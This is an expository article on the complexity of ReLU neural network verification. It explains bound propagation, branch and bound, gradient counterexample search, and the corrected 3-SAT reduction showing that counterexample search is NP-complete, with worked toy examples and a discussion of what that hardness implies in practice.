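# How hard is ReLU network verification? NP-completeness and the behaviour of practical solvers

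## What is a ReLU verification query, and how do solvers answer it?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a specified way on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because each test covers one input and the set usually contains infinitely many. A network may pass every test its developers run and still fail on an input they did not try.

Neural network verification borrows its methods from program verification, which proves software correct, but it has to settle for proving narrower properties. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks to recognize cats. People can write down, for example, the property that a slight change in brightness does not change an image's label.

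### ReLU networks

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a simple function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" when its sum z is positive and "off" otherwise. In symbols, layer i computes

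z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ and then x⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the input, W⁽ⁱ⁾ the table of weights and b⁽ⁱ⁾ the list of biases. The last layer leaves out the ReLU, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ReLU layers and a linear output layer.

Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) use two small networks to show why a proof is useful. The first has three ReLUs and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. The second has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. On the positive inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to approximate the maximum. But on (−5, −3) all three ReLUs output zero, and the network returns its output bias of 0.07 when the maximum is −3.

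### The query and its two answers

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property of the outputs. The question is whether the property holds for every allowed input. The answer is "holds" if it does and "violated" if at least one allowed input, called a counterexample, breaks it.

A widely used set of queries concerns ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and gives each possible manoeuvre a score, where the lowest score is best. One property, which Albarghouthi quotes, is that the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, one's own speed is at least 1,145 and the other's is at most 60.

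The most studied property is local robustness, meaning that the label of a correctly classified input x₀ stays the same when each coordinate changes by at most ε. The allowed inputs form a box around x₀, which has 784 dimensions for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. The usual test uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The property holds if the margin against every rival is positive throughout the box, so a solver has to find the smallest value of each margin on the box, or at least bound it from below.

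The literature labels the two answers inconsistently. Most papers state a query as a search for a counterexample, so "sat" (satisfiable) means the property is violated and "unsat" means it holds. But *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses "SAT" for a subproblem that satisfies the property.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU neurons. Call them the sum neuron and the difference neuron:

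s = a + b, d = a − b, y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(d) − 1.5.

Here y is the margin of class A over class B. At the input (2, 2) the sum is 4 and the difference is 0, so y = 2.5 and the network classifies the input as A. The question is whether it still does so when a and b may each change by up to 1. The allowed inputs are the square where a and b both lie between 1 and 3, and the property to verify is y > 0.

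The approach that needs the least computation is to push the input ranges through the network. The sum s lies between 2 and 6, and the difference d between −2 and 2. So ReLU(s) lies between 2 and 6, ReLU(d) between 0 and 2, and y between 2 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.5 and 6 − 0 − 1.5 = 4.5. Because the lower bound is negative, this range doesn't answer the query. The bound of −1.5 combines the smallest sum, which needs a = b = 1, with the largest difference, which needs a = 3 and b = 1, and no single input gives both.

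The ranges still show that the sum neuron is on for every allowed input, so ReLU(s) is just s. Such a neuron is called stable. The difference neuron is unstable because its range straddles zero. Stability depends on the input set as well as the weights. If the inputs could move by 3 instead of 1, s would range from −2 to 10 and the sum neuron would be unstable too. Stability also depends on how tight the bounds are, since a loose range may straddle zero when the true one does not.

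A better bound comes from replacing the unstable ReLU with a straight line. Between l = −2 and u = 2, the graph of ReLU(d) never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints, so ReLU(d) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l) = (d + 2)/2. The network subtracts ReLU(d), so an overestimate of it gives an underestimate of y:

y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 2)/2 − 1.5 = 0.5a + 1.5b − 2.5.

Its minimum on the square is −0.5, at a = b = 1. This improves on −1.5 because the formula now reflects that s and d share the same inputs, but it still isn't enough. At (1, 1) the true ReLU(d) is 0 while the line allows 1, and this gap of 1 accounts for the whole error.

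So split the difference neuron into its two cases.

- If it is off, then a ≤ b and y = a + b − 1.5. The allowed inputs form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), where y is 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5.
- If it is on, then a ≥ b and y = (a + b) − (a − b) − 1.5 = 2b − 1.5. The corners are (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 3), where y is 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5.

Each case is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. The minimum of a linear program like this one always lies at a corner, and general methods find it quickly even with many variables. Both minima are 0.5, which is above zero, and the two triangles cover the square, so the query holds.

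### From the toy to real solvers

An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the whole network computes one affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The set of inputs that share such a function is a linear region, like each of the two triangles above. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ activation patterns. The toy network has up to four, but its sum neuron is stable, which leaves two. Solving two linear programs was therefore enough to answer the query.

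The same structure lets people use general-purpose software. Each ReLU becomes an either/or statement: either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. Together, these statements describe the network exactly, in a formula whose size is proportional to the network's. People can give this formula to a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic, or to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs with some yes-or-no variables.

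The leading specialised tools work more like the hand calculation. They use bound propagation, which generalises the line trick. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, replacing each unstable ReLU with linear bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used version called CROWN, which starts from the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain, as in the toy example when a and b replaced s and d. Where the network adds a ReLU instead of subtracting it, the method needs a line below the graph, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. A refinement, α-CROWN, tunes these slopes to tighten the final bound.

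The last step takes very little computation, because a linear function on a box reaches its minimum when each input is at one end of its range. The whole procedure runs very well on graphics processors. A linear programming solver can use both of the natural lines below the ReLU at once (zero and z itself), along with the line above it. This gives relatively tight bounds, but the solver is slower and hard to run in parallel.

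When the bounds are too loose to answer the query, the solver uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem with the neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each of them. If a subproblem's lower bound on the margin is above zero, it needs no further splitting. Otherwise the solver splits it again, forming a tree with the original query at its root. A solver can split the input box instead, as the competition entry PyRAT does on small problems, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that this becomes inefficient when there are many inputs.

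The amount of branching depends heavily on which neuron the solver splits on. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example with x₁ between −1 and 1, x₂ between 0 and 1, and two neurons p = 2x₁ and q = x₁ − x₂. The output is −ReLU(p) + ReLU(q), and the question is whether it can be −0.5 or below. It can, since the output at (0.3, 0.7) is −0.6. If the solver splits on p, then in the branch where p is off, x₁ ≤ 0, so q cannot be positive either. The output is therefore 0, and the branch closes immediately. If the solver splits on q instead, the constraint in the branch where q is off is only x₁ ≤ x₂, which leaves p undecided, so the solver has to split again.

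If q is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so p is on as well, although Swisa and Katz write that p stays undecided in this case. Whether a solver detects this depends on how it computes bounds. Plain bound propagation cannot use the condition q ≥ 0 when it bounds p, so it works from the range of x₁ and returns p ≥ −2. Wang and colleagues fixed this with little extra computation. Because q is never negative in this branch, subtracting any non-negative multiple of it from p gives a lower bound on p: p ≥ 2x₁ − β(x₁ − x₂) for every β ≥ 0. With β = 2 the right-hand side is 2x₂, which is at least 0, so p is stable. The method finds good values of β by gradient ascent, with one β for each split neuron.

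Ignoring the split conditions can leave a solver with a case it can never close, as well as slow it down. Some combinations of on and off ReLUs match no input, and a solver that ignores the conditions may fail to detect that such a case is empty.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier always answers "holds" or "violated" if it has enough time. Branch and bound is complete because each split removes the error from one neuron, so no error remains after the last unstable neuron is split, provided that the solver enforces the split conditions. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". The standard example is bound propagation without splitting, which would have stopped at −0.5 on the toy example and answered "unknown", although the query holds. In practice, time is limited. Every query in the field's annual competition has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches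 it gives the user no more information than an incomplete one that answers "unknown".

### Looking for counterexamples

One counterexample is enough to show that a query is violated, and most tools look for one with a gradient attack before they try to prove with bounds that the query holds. The attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box and computes the gradient of the margin, which is how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate. It then moves every coordinate one step in the direction that lowers the margin, moves any that have left the box back into it, and repeats.

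If the toy network's last constant is changed from 1.5 to 2.5, the query is violated. An attack can start at (2, 2.5), where the difference neuron is off and y = 2. Here y increases with both inputs, so the attack lowers both. A step of size 1 reaches (1, 1.5), where y = 0. A second step reaches (0, 0.5), which is outside the square, so the attack moves the point back to (1, 1), where y = −0.5. This point is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

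A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists. With the original constant, the same steps end at y = 0.5, which is the true minimum, but the attack does not prove that it is. On larger networks, the attack can also get stuck at a local minimum far above the global one.

An attack followed by one round of bounding can settle many queries. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe SuperSimple, an entry that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track.

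Because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, a counterexample very close to the boundary may violate the property in the verifier's calculation but not when the network is run. The 2026 competition gave full credit to counterexamples that missed the output constraints by at most 0.0001, but did not accept them as refuting another tool's result that the query holds.

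### P, NP and coNP

Results on how hard these queries are use terms from computational complexity, which classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the instance. For a verification query, the size is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the network and the property.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Linear programming is in P. Checking all 2ᴺ activation patterns takes exponential time, because each additional ReLU doubles the work.

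NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the evidence may be much harder than checking it. The classic NP problem is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula "(u or v) and (not u or not v)" is satisfiable, and the evidence is the choice "u true, v false".

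coNP is the mirror image, the class where every "no" has such evidence. "Is this formula false under every choice?" belongs to coNP, because a single choice that makes it true refutes the claim.

A verification query can be phrased as either an NP or a coNP question. Asking whether a counterexample exists is an NP question, because the counterexample is evidence for a yes answer. Asking whether the property holds for every allowed input swaps yes and no, so it is a coNP question. This asymmetry shows up in the competition, which requires a concrete input from any tool that reports a violation but does not yet require a checkable proof from a tool that reports "holds". Ladner and colleagues list that as a longer-term goal. A branch-and-bound tree is such a proof, but it can be enormous.

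A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast method for Y then gives a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X, apart from the time the translation takes. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. SAT is NP-complete, and so is the counterexample question for ReLU networks, by a reduction from SAT. The "holds for every input" question is therefore coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

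### The puzzle

A network with 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) activation patterns, too many for any computer to check one at a time. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no algorithm settles every query in polynomial time. Yet three solvers in the 2026 competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. Similarly, deciding the formulas that SMT solvers handle is NP-complete, as Albarghouthi remarks, but the algorithms still scale to large formulas.

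## Why is ReLU verification NP-complete?

To prove that a problem is NP-complete, one must show that it is in NP and reduce a known NP-complete problem, such as SAT, to it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) offered both parts in an appendix to *Reluplex*, a paper mainly about their solver of the same name. The solver extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs. They used it to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, when dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The theorem gave them reason to expect poor performance in the worst case.

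The theorem is true, but each part of the original proof contains an error. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and corrected both errors in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. "Reachability" is their name for the counterexample question of whether some allowed input can produce an output that breaks the property.

### The errors in the 2017 proof

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the evidence that a query is violated. A counterexample is easy to check, but NP also requires the length of the evidence to be at most polynomial in the size of the query. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on how many digits are needed. Their argument therefore did not rule out violated queries whose only counterexamples take exponentially many digits to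 write down.

The error in the hardness part is worse because it breaks the construction. Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, a version of SAT that is also NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

Each variable in the formula becomes one network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU makes two or three true literals count the same as one. The sum over all clauses is the number of true clauses, and a formula with m clauses is satisfiable if that sum can reach m.

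This works if every input is exactly 0 or 1. But linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs, and any linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. So Katz and colleagues added a check for each input x. The network computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and the property requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass. As Sälzer and Lange point out, x = 2ε passes too, because both terms are then zero and zero is an allowed value. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes.

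If every input is 1/2, then every literal is also 1/2, negated or not. The literals of each clause add up to 3/2, so each clause counts as true, and all the checks pass as well. Under this construction, every formula would therefore count as satisfiable, even the unsatisfiable ones.

A 2018 proof by Ruan and colleagues has a similar problem, according to Sälzer and Lange. It represents true and false by the sign of a number, but addition does not always preserve signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues later corrected their check in an extended version of the Reluplex paper, but still gave no bound on the digits.

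### Why the problem is in NP

Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as evidence. It has one bit per ReLU, so it is always shorter than the description of the network. To check a pattern, a computer replaces each ReLU's either/or statement with the case given by the pattern, which is z ≥ 0 and output = z if the neuron is on, or z ≤ 0 and output = 0 if it is off.

It then adds the constraints on the inputs and a constraint that the network's output violates the property. No ReLU remains, so the result is a linear program about as large as the query, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

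Some on/off pattern passes this check exactly when the query has a counterexample. If the linear program for a pattern has a solution, its constraints force every neuron to take the value the network would compute, so the input part of the solution is a counterexample. Conversely, if the query has a counterexample, running the network on it shows which neurons are on and which are off, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution.

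The violated version of the earlier two-neuron network is y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b) − 2.5, with a and b between 1 and 3. The evidence is that the sum neuron is on and the difference neuron is off. The computer writes down a + b ≥ 0, a − b ≤ 0, the ranges of a and b, and a + b − 2.5 ≤ 0. The point (1, 1) satisfies all of them. If the property were y ≥ 0 instead of y > 0, a counterexample would need y < 0. Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so the computer would minimise y and check whether the minimum is below zero.

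The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that the same argument gives the missing bound on the digits. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. Every violated query therefore has a counterexample of polynomial length, so the input can serve as evidence, as originally proposed. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses a rational input of polynomial length in this way for networks four neurons wide.

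The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Without them, a query is a single linear program. With N ReLUs, a computer can try all 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear program for each. For N = 20, that is about a million linear programs, however many inputs the network has. If N stays below some fixed number, the total time is polynomial. Sälzer and Lange extend the proof to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, using the piece each neuron is on as the evidence.

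### The reduction from 3-SAT

Sälzer and Lange repair the hardness proof by keeping the two ReLUs of the faulty check but setting ε to 1/2. The sum ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) is the distance between x and 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, the sum equals 1/2 only at the two ends, so requiring it to be 1/2 forces x to be 0 or 1.

Their first repaired network has a separate output for each of these checks, and another for the number of true clauses. They then show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

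y = Σᵢ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The term sⱼ is the sum of the three literals in clause j, where a plain variable contributes xᵢ and a negated one contributes 1 − xᵢ. The allowed inputs are all points with coordinates between 0 and 1. The network has 2n + m ReLUs, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when some allowed input gives y = n/2.

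Each variable's pair of ReLUs adds at most 1/2 to y, and the clause neurons only subtract from it, so y can never exceed n/2.

If the formula is satisfiable, we can set each input to 1 or 0 according to a satisfying assignment. Each pair then adds exactly 1/2. Each clause has at least one true literal, so sⱼ is at least 1 and the clause's neuron outputs 0. The total is therefore n/2.

Suppose some allowed input gives y = n/2. Then each pair adds the full 1/2 and each clause neuron outputs 0, since otherwise y would be less than n/2. A pair adds 1/2 only if its input is 0 or 1, so every input is 0 or 1. A clause neuron outputs 0 only if its sⱼ is at least 1, and since the literals are all 0 or 1, each clause contains a true literal. The input is therefore an assignment that satisfies the formula.

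The network has n(2n + m) weights, each −1, 0 or 1, so the translation runs in polynomial time. Finding counterexamples is therefore NP-hard. SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the annual competition, tests solvers on encodings of this kind.

### A formula with four variables and three clauses

Sälzer and Lange illustrate their construction with the formula

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃),

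where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It has n = 4 and m = 3, so the one-layer network has 8 + 3 = 11 ReLUs, and the value to reach is n/2 = 2. After simplification, the three clause neurons are

- clause 1: ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂),
- clause 2: ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1),
- clause 3: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

The table gives the output for five inputs.

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum over variables | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | y |
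|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

When every input is 0 or 1, y is 2 minus the number of false clauses. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 2, so the formula is satisfied when X₁ and X₂ are true and the other two variables are false. Setting every input to 1/2, which passed every test in the 2017 construction, now gives y = 0.

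In this network, an activation pattern is almost a truth assignment. If xᵢ is below 1/2, the left ReLU of its pair is on and the right one is off, and above 1/2 the reverse is true. A solver that splits on these neurons therefore sets one variable after another to "false" or "true".

Bounding without splitting can't distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones here, because it gives y ≤ n/2 for both. Each pair's two ReLUs have inputs between −1/2 and 1/2, so the straight lines above them are (1 − x)/2 and x/2. These add up to 1/2 for every x, so the relaxed pair can contribute its full 1/2 anywhere in the box, even at x = 1/2, where the clause neurons subtract nothing. Every pair has the same looseness that branch and bound had to remove from one neuron of the toy network.

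### Unsatisfiable formulas stay at least 1 below the target

If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause contains three different variables, then y is at most n/2 − 1 on the whole box. The proof uses rounding.

For any allowed input, let rᵢ be the distance that xᵢ moves when rounded to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The pair for xᵢ contributes 1/2 − rᵢ, so the first sum is n/2 minus the rounding loss, which is the total of all the rᵢ.

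The rounded point is a truth assignment. Since the formula is unsatisfiable, the assignment makes some clause false, which means that all three of its literals round to 0. Before rounding, each of these literals had the value rᵢ of its own variable, so the three added up to r_a + r_b + r_c, where a, b and c are the clause's variables. The clause's neuron therefore subtracts at least 1 − r_a − r_b − r_c. The other clause neurons subtract zero or more, so

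y ≤ n/2 − (r₁ + … + rₙ) − (1 − r_a − r_b − r_c) ≤ n/2 − 1.

The last step holds because the sum of the rᵢ already includes r_a, r_b and r_c. Moving the inputs away from 0 and 1 can reduce the loss from the false clause, but it increases the rounding loss by at least as much. For example, the input in the last row of the table rounds to (0, 0, 0, 0). Its rounding loss is 0.6 and clause 1 subtracts another 0.7, which leaves 0.7, less than the value of 1 at the rounded point.

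A small unsatisfiable formula shows that the bound is tight. It has three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false. The network has 14 ReLUs, the target is 1.5, and y is 0.5 at each of the eight corners of the cube.

The condition on the clauses matters because the formula (X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X) is unsatisfiable, yet at x = 1/3 its network gives y = 1/6, only 1/3 below the target of 1/2. The condition is no real restriction, since adding variables removes repetitions. For instance, (X ∨ X ∨ Y) can be replaced by (X ∨ Y ∨ Z) ∧ (X ∨ Y ∨ ¬Z), where Z is a new variable.

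Because the gap is 1, a method that found the maximum of y with an error below 1/2 would decide every 3-SAT formula. The hardness therefore does not depend on telling n/2 apart from a number just below it. However, the gap stays at 1 as the network grows, and the result on noisy weights in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) requires a gap that grows with the number of clauses.

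The gap also turns the construction into an ordinary local robustness query. Class B gets the score y, and class A gets the constant score n/2 − 1/2. At the centre of the box, where every input is 1/2, y is 0 and the network outputs A. If the formula is satisfiable, some input in the box lowers A's margin to −1/2. If it is unsatisfiable, the margin never drops below 1/2. This box has radius 1/2, far larger than the perturbations usually considered, but multiplying the hidden layer's weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting its biases gives the same query on a box of radius ε, so a small radius alone does not make the problem easy.

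### NP-complete to refute, coNP-complete to prove

Since finding a counterexample is NP-complete, proving that none exists is coNP-complete. In the reduction, the property "y < n/2" holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and unsatisfiability is the standard coNP-complete problem. The phrase "verification is NP-complete" usually refers to the search for a counterexample, and Katz and colleagues stated their theorem in that form.

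Both statements still hold for richer properties. Bollig proves them for a logic whose formulas can combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or" and can refer to networks several times. For example, such a formula can be used to check whether two different inputs ever give the same output. Sälzer and Lange explain that "or" adds no difficulty because the evidence can also record which alternative is true.

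*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies the coNP version of the problem, which asks whether a network maps every point of a polyhedron P into a polyhedron Q. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, it proves that the problem is coNP-hard when Q = {y ≤ t}, for every threshold t and every P that contains an open set. The paper describes this case as previously open. But with the gap, Sälzer and Lange's reduction already covers the case where P is the unit cube, because y ≤ n/2 − 1 holds everywhere on the cube exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The 2024 proof extends the result to other choices of P and t.

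### Hardness with three weight values

Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, finding a counterexample is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the particular weights and biases in their first repaired network (−1, 0, 1/2 and 1), which a trained network is unlikely to contain in that combination.

The proof again forces each input to take one of two values, but the values now depend on c and d. The network computes

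d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

for each input x. If x is negative this equals d + c²x, and if x is positive it equals d − cdx. It is zero at x = −d/c² and x = 1/c and nowhere else, so the property requires it to be zero and lets these two values stand for false and true. With c = d = 1 they are −1 and 1.

The available weights no longer allow the simple negation 1 − x, so each variable gets a second input, and an extra output check forces the second to be the negative of the first. A formula with n variables needs 2n inputs and 2n + 1 outputs. The network has seven layers, not counting the input. Many of its hidden neurons are identity neurons, which output their weighted sum unchanged and mostly carry values forward to the layer that needs them. If c = d and the constraints may link several inputs, the two values −c and c are enough, without zero.

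Verification remains NP-hard even when each ReLU takes only one input and only identity neurons can add several inputs together. In the reduction from 3-SAT, the ReLUs only force the inputs to be 0 or 1, and each clause becomes a linear constraint on an output, requiring its three literals to sum to at least 1. Satisfying linear constraints is easy when the variables can take any value in a range but NP-hard when they must be 0 or 1, so the hardness comes from the ReLUs restricting the inputs to those two values.

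Sälzer and Lange conclude that the conditions for hardness "are easily met in practical applications" and that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification are unlikely. This is reasonable for classes defined by layer count or permitted weights, since each such class contains the encoded formulas. Narrow networks can encode formulas too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) reduces 3-SAT to verification of narrow networks by packing a whole truth assignment into the base-4 digits of a single input. However, a particular trained network with weights −c, 0 and d need not resemble an encoded formula.

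## What does NP-completeness rule out, and what does it leave open?

NP-completeness concerns algorithms that must handle every possible query. People often draw further conclusions from it, about one network or about networks in general, and some are wrong. The table lists the common ones.

| Inference | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm answers every query correctly | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
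| A fast verifier that is never wrong answers "unknown" on infinitely many queries | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| Some queries that hold have no short proof | Yes, if NP ≠ coNP |
| Accepting approximate answers makes the worst queries easy | No |
| A given network is hard to verify | No |
| Most queries are hard | No |
| Each additional neuron doubles the cost | No |

### Why a fast verifier must sometimes answer "unknown"

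Suppose a verifier runs in polynomial time, is never wrong, and answers "unknown" on only finitely many queries. Its developers could settle those queries once, however long that took, and store the answers in a table. The verifier would then answer every query correctly in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, then any polynomial-time verifier that is never wrong must answer "unknown" on infinitely many queries, and a complete verifier with a polynomial time limit must time out on infinitely many.

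An infinite list of bad queries could still be sparse, with perhaps one at each size. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects results that exclude this. If a polynomial-time algorithm for even one NP-hard problem errs on fewer instances of length n than some polynomial in n, then P = NP. If the number of errors stays below 2 to the power n^ε for every ε > 0, P might still differ from NP, but other classes that most complexity theorists believe to be different would coincide. The results also cover verifiers that answer "unknown" instead of erring, because replacing each "unknown" with a guess adds at most one error.

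### Most queries may still be easy

The number of hard instances of length n can grow faster than any polynomial in n and still be a negligible share of the 2ⁿ strings of that length. Hemaspaandra and Williams illustrate this with a trick called padding, which appends |x|² + 2 ones to each instance x of any NP-complete problem, where |x| is the length of x. The padded problem is still NP-complete, because adding the ones takes polynomial time. An instance of 99 bits becomes a string of 9,902 bits. A program that answers "no" to everything is then wrong on at most 2⁹⁹ of the 2⁹⁹⁰² strings of that length, so it is almost always right but useless for solving the original problem.

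NP-completeness alone doesn't determine how common hard instances are. *The Opacity of Backbones* (2016) notes that nobody knows for certain how often problems in NP but outside coNP are hard, and deciding whether a network has a counterexample is one of these problems unless NP = coNP. Counting hard input strings is also a poor guide to practice, because it gives every string equal weight, while people mostly want to verify trained networks. Proving that verification is hard for random weights requires a separate argument.

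A single query can't be NP-complete, because complexity theory classifies infinite families of instances. One of two very short programs, "print holds" and "print violated", answers the query immediately, although we may not know which. Similarly, for any finite set of queries, including all 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition, some program gives the right answers from a stored list. To find out whether today's solvers can decide queries about a particular network, people have to run them.

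### Trying every activation pattern

For any fixed network, the earlier method of solving one linear program per activation pattern takes polynomial time. If k ReLUs are unstable, it solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs, and k can't exceed the number of ReLUs in the network, whatever the input set and property.

Verification takes polynomial time for every fixed network, but that bound gives no useful information about how long a user has to wait. At one millisecond per linear program, solving 2ᵏ programs for k unstable ReLUs takes about 17 minutes when k = 20 and about 35 years when k = 40. A million machines would reduce the 35 years to 18 minutes, but they would need 37 years for k = 60. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, a single machine would need about 6 × 10⁷⁹ years.

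The figure 2ᵏ is an upper bound on the number of cases, and a solver may have to check far fewer. A stable neuron adds no cases, and branch and bound can discard a large group of patterns with one bound. P ≠ NP also doesn't imply that the worst queries take exponential time. For example, a running time of n to the power log₂ n grows faster than every polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

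Showing that worst-case time grows exponentially requires a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(δn). The reduction from 3-SAT extends this bound to verification because the hard formulas need only have a number of clauses proportional to n, which keeps the network's size proportional to n. The worst queries with N ReLUs would then take time exponential in N, but the constant in the exponent could be small. If it were 0.01, the time would double with every 100 ReLUs.

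### Short counterexamples and long proofs

A violated query always has a short certificate, its counterexample. For a query that holds, nobody knows of a certificate that is always short. If one existed, the "holds" question would be in NP. Since that question is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are equal, though nobody has disproved it.

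If NP ≠ coNP, even a solver that could always pick the best neuron to split on, with no computation, would need search trees of more than polynomial size on some queries where the property holds. Otherwise, the trees would serve as short certificates for all such queries, which NP ≠ coNP rules out. P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply this limit. Better branching rules can help on many queries, but they can't keep every tree to polynomial size.

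Many individual queries have short proofs. One example is the earlier two-neuron query, whether y > 0 when a and b lie between 1 and 3. If the difference neuron is off, y = a + b − 1.5, and adding a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 gives y ≥ 0.5. If it is on, y = 2b − 1.5, and doubling b ≥ 1 also gives y ≥ 0.5. The proof consists of the case split and the multipliers on these two constraints, (1, 1) when the neuron is off and (0, 2) when it is on, so a checker only has to multiply and add.

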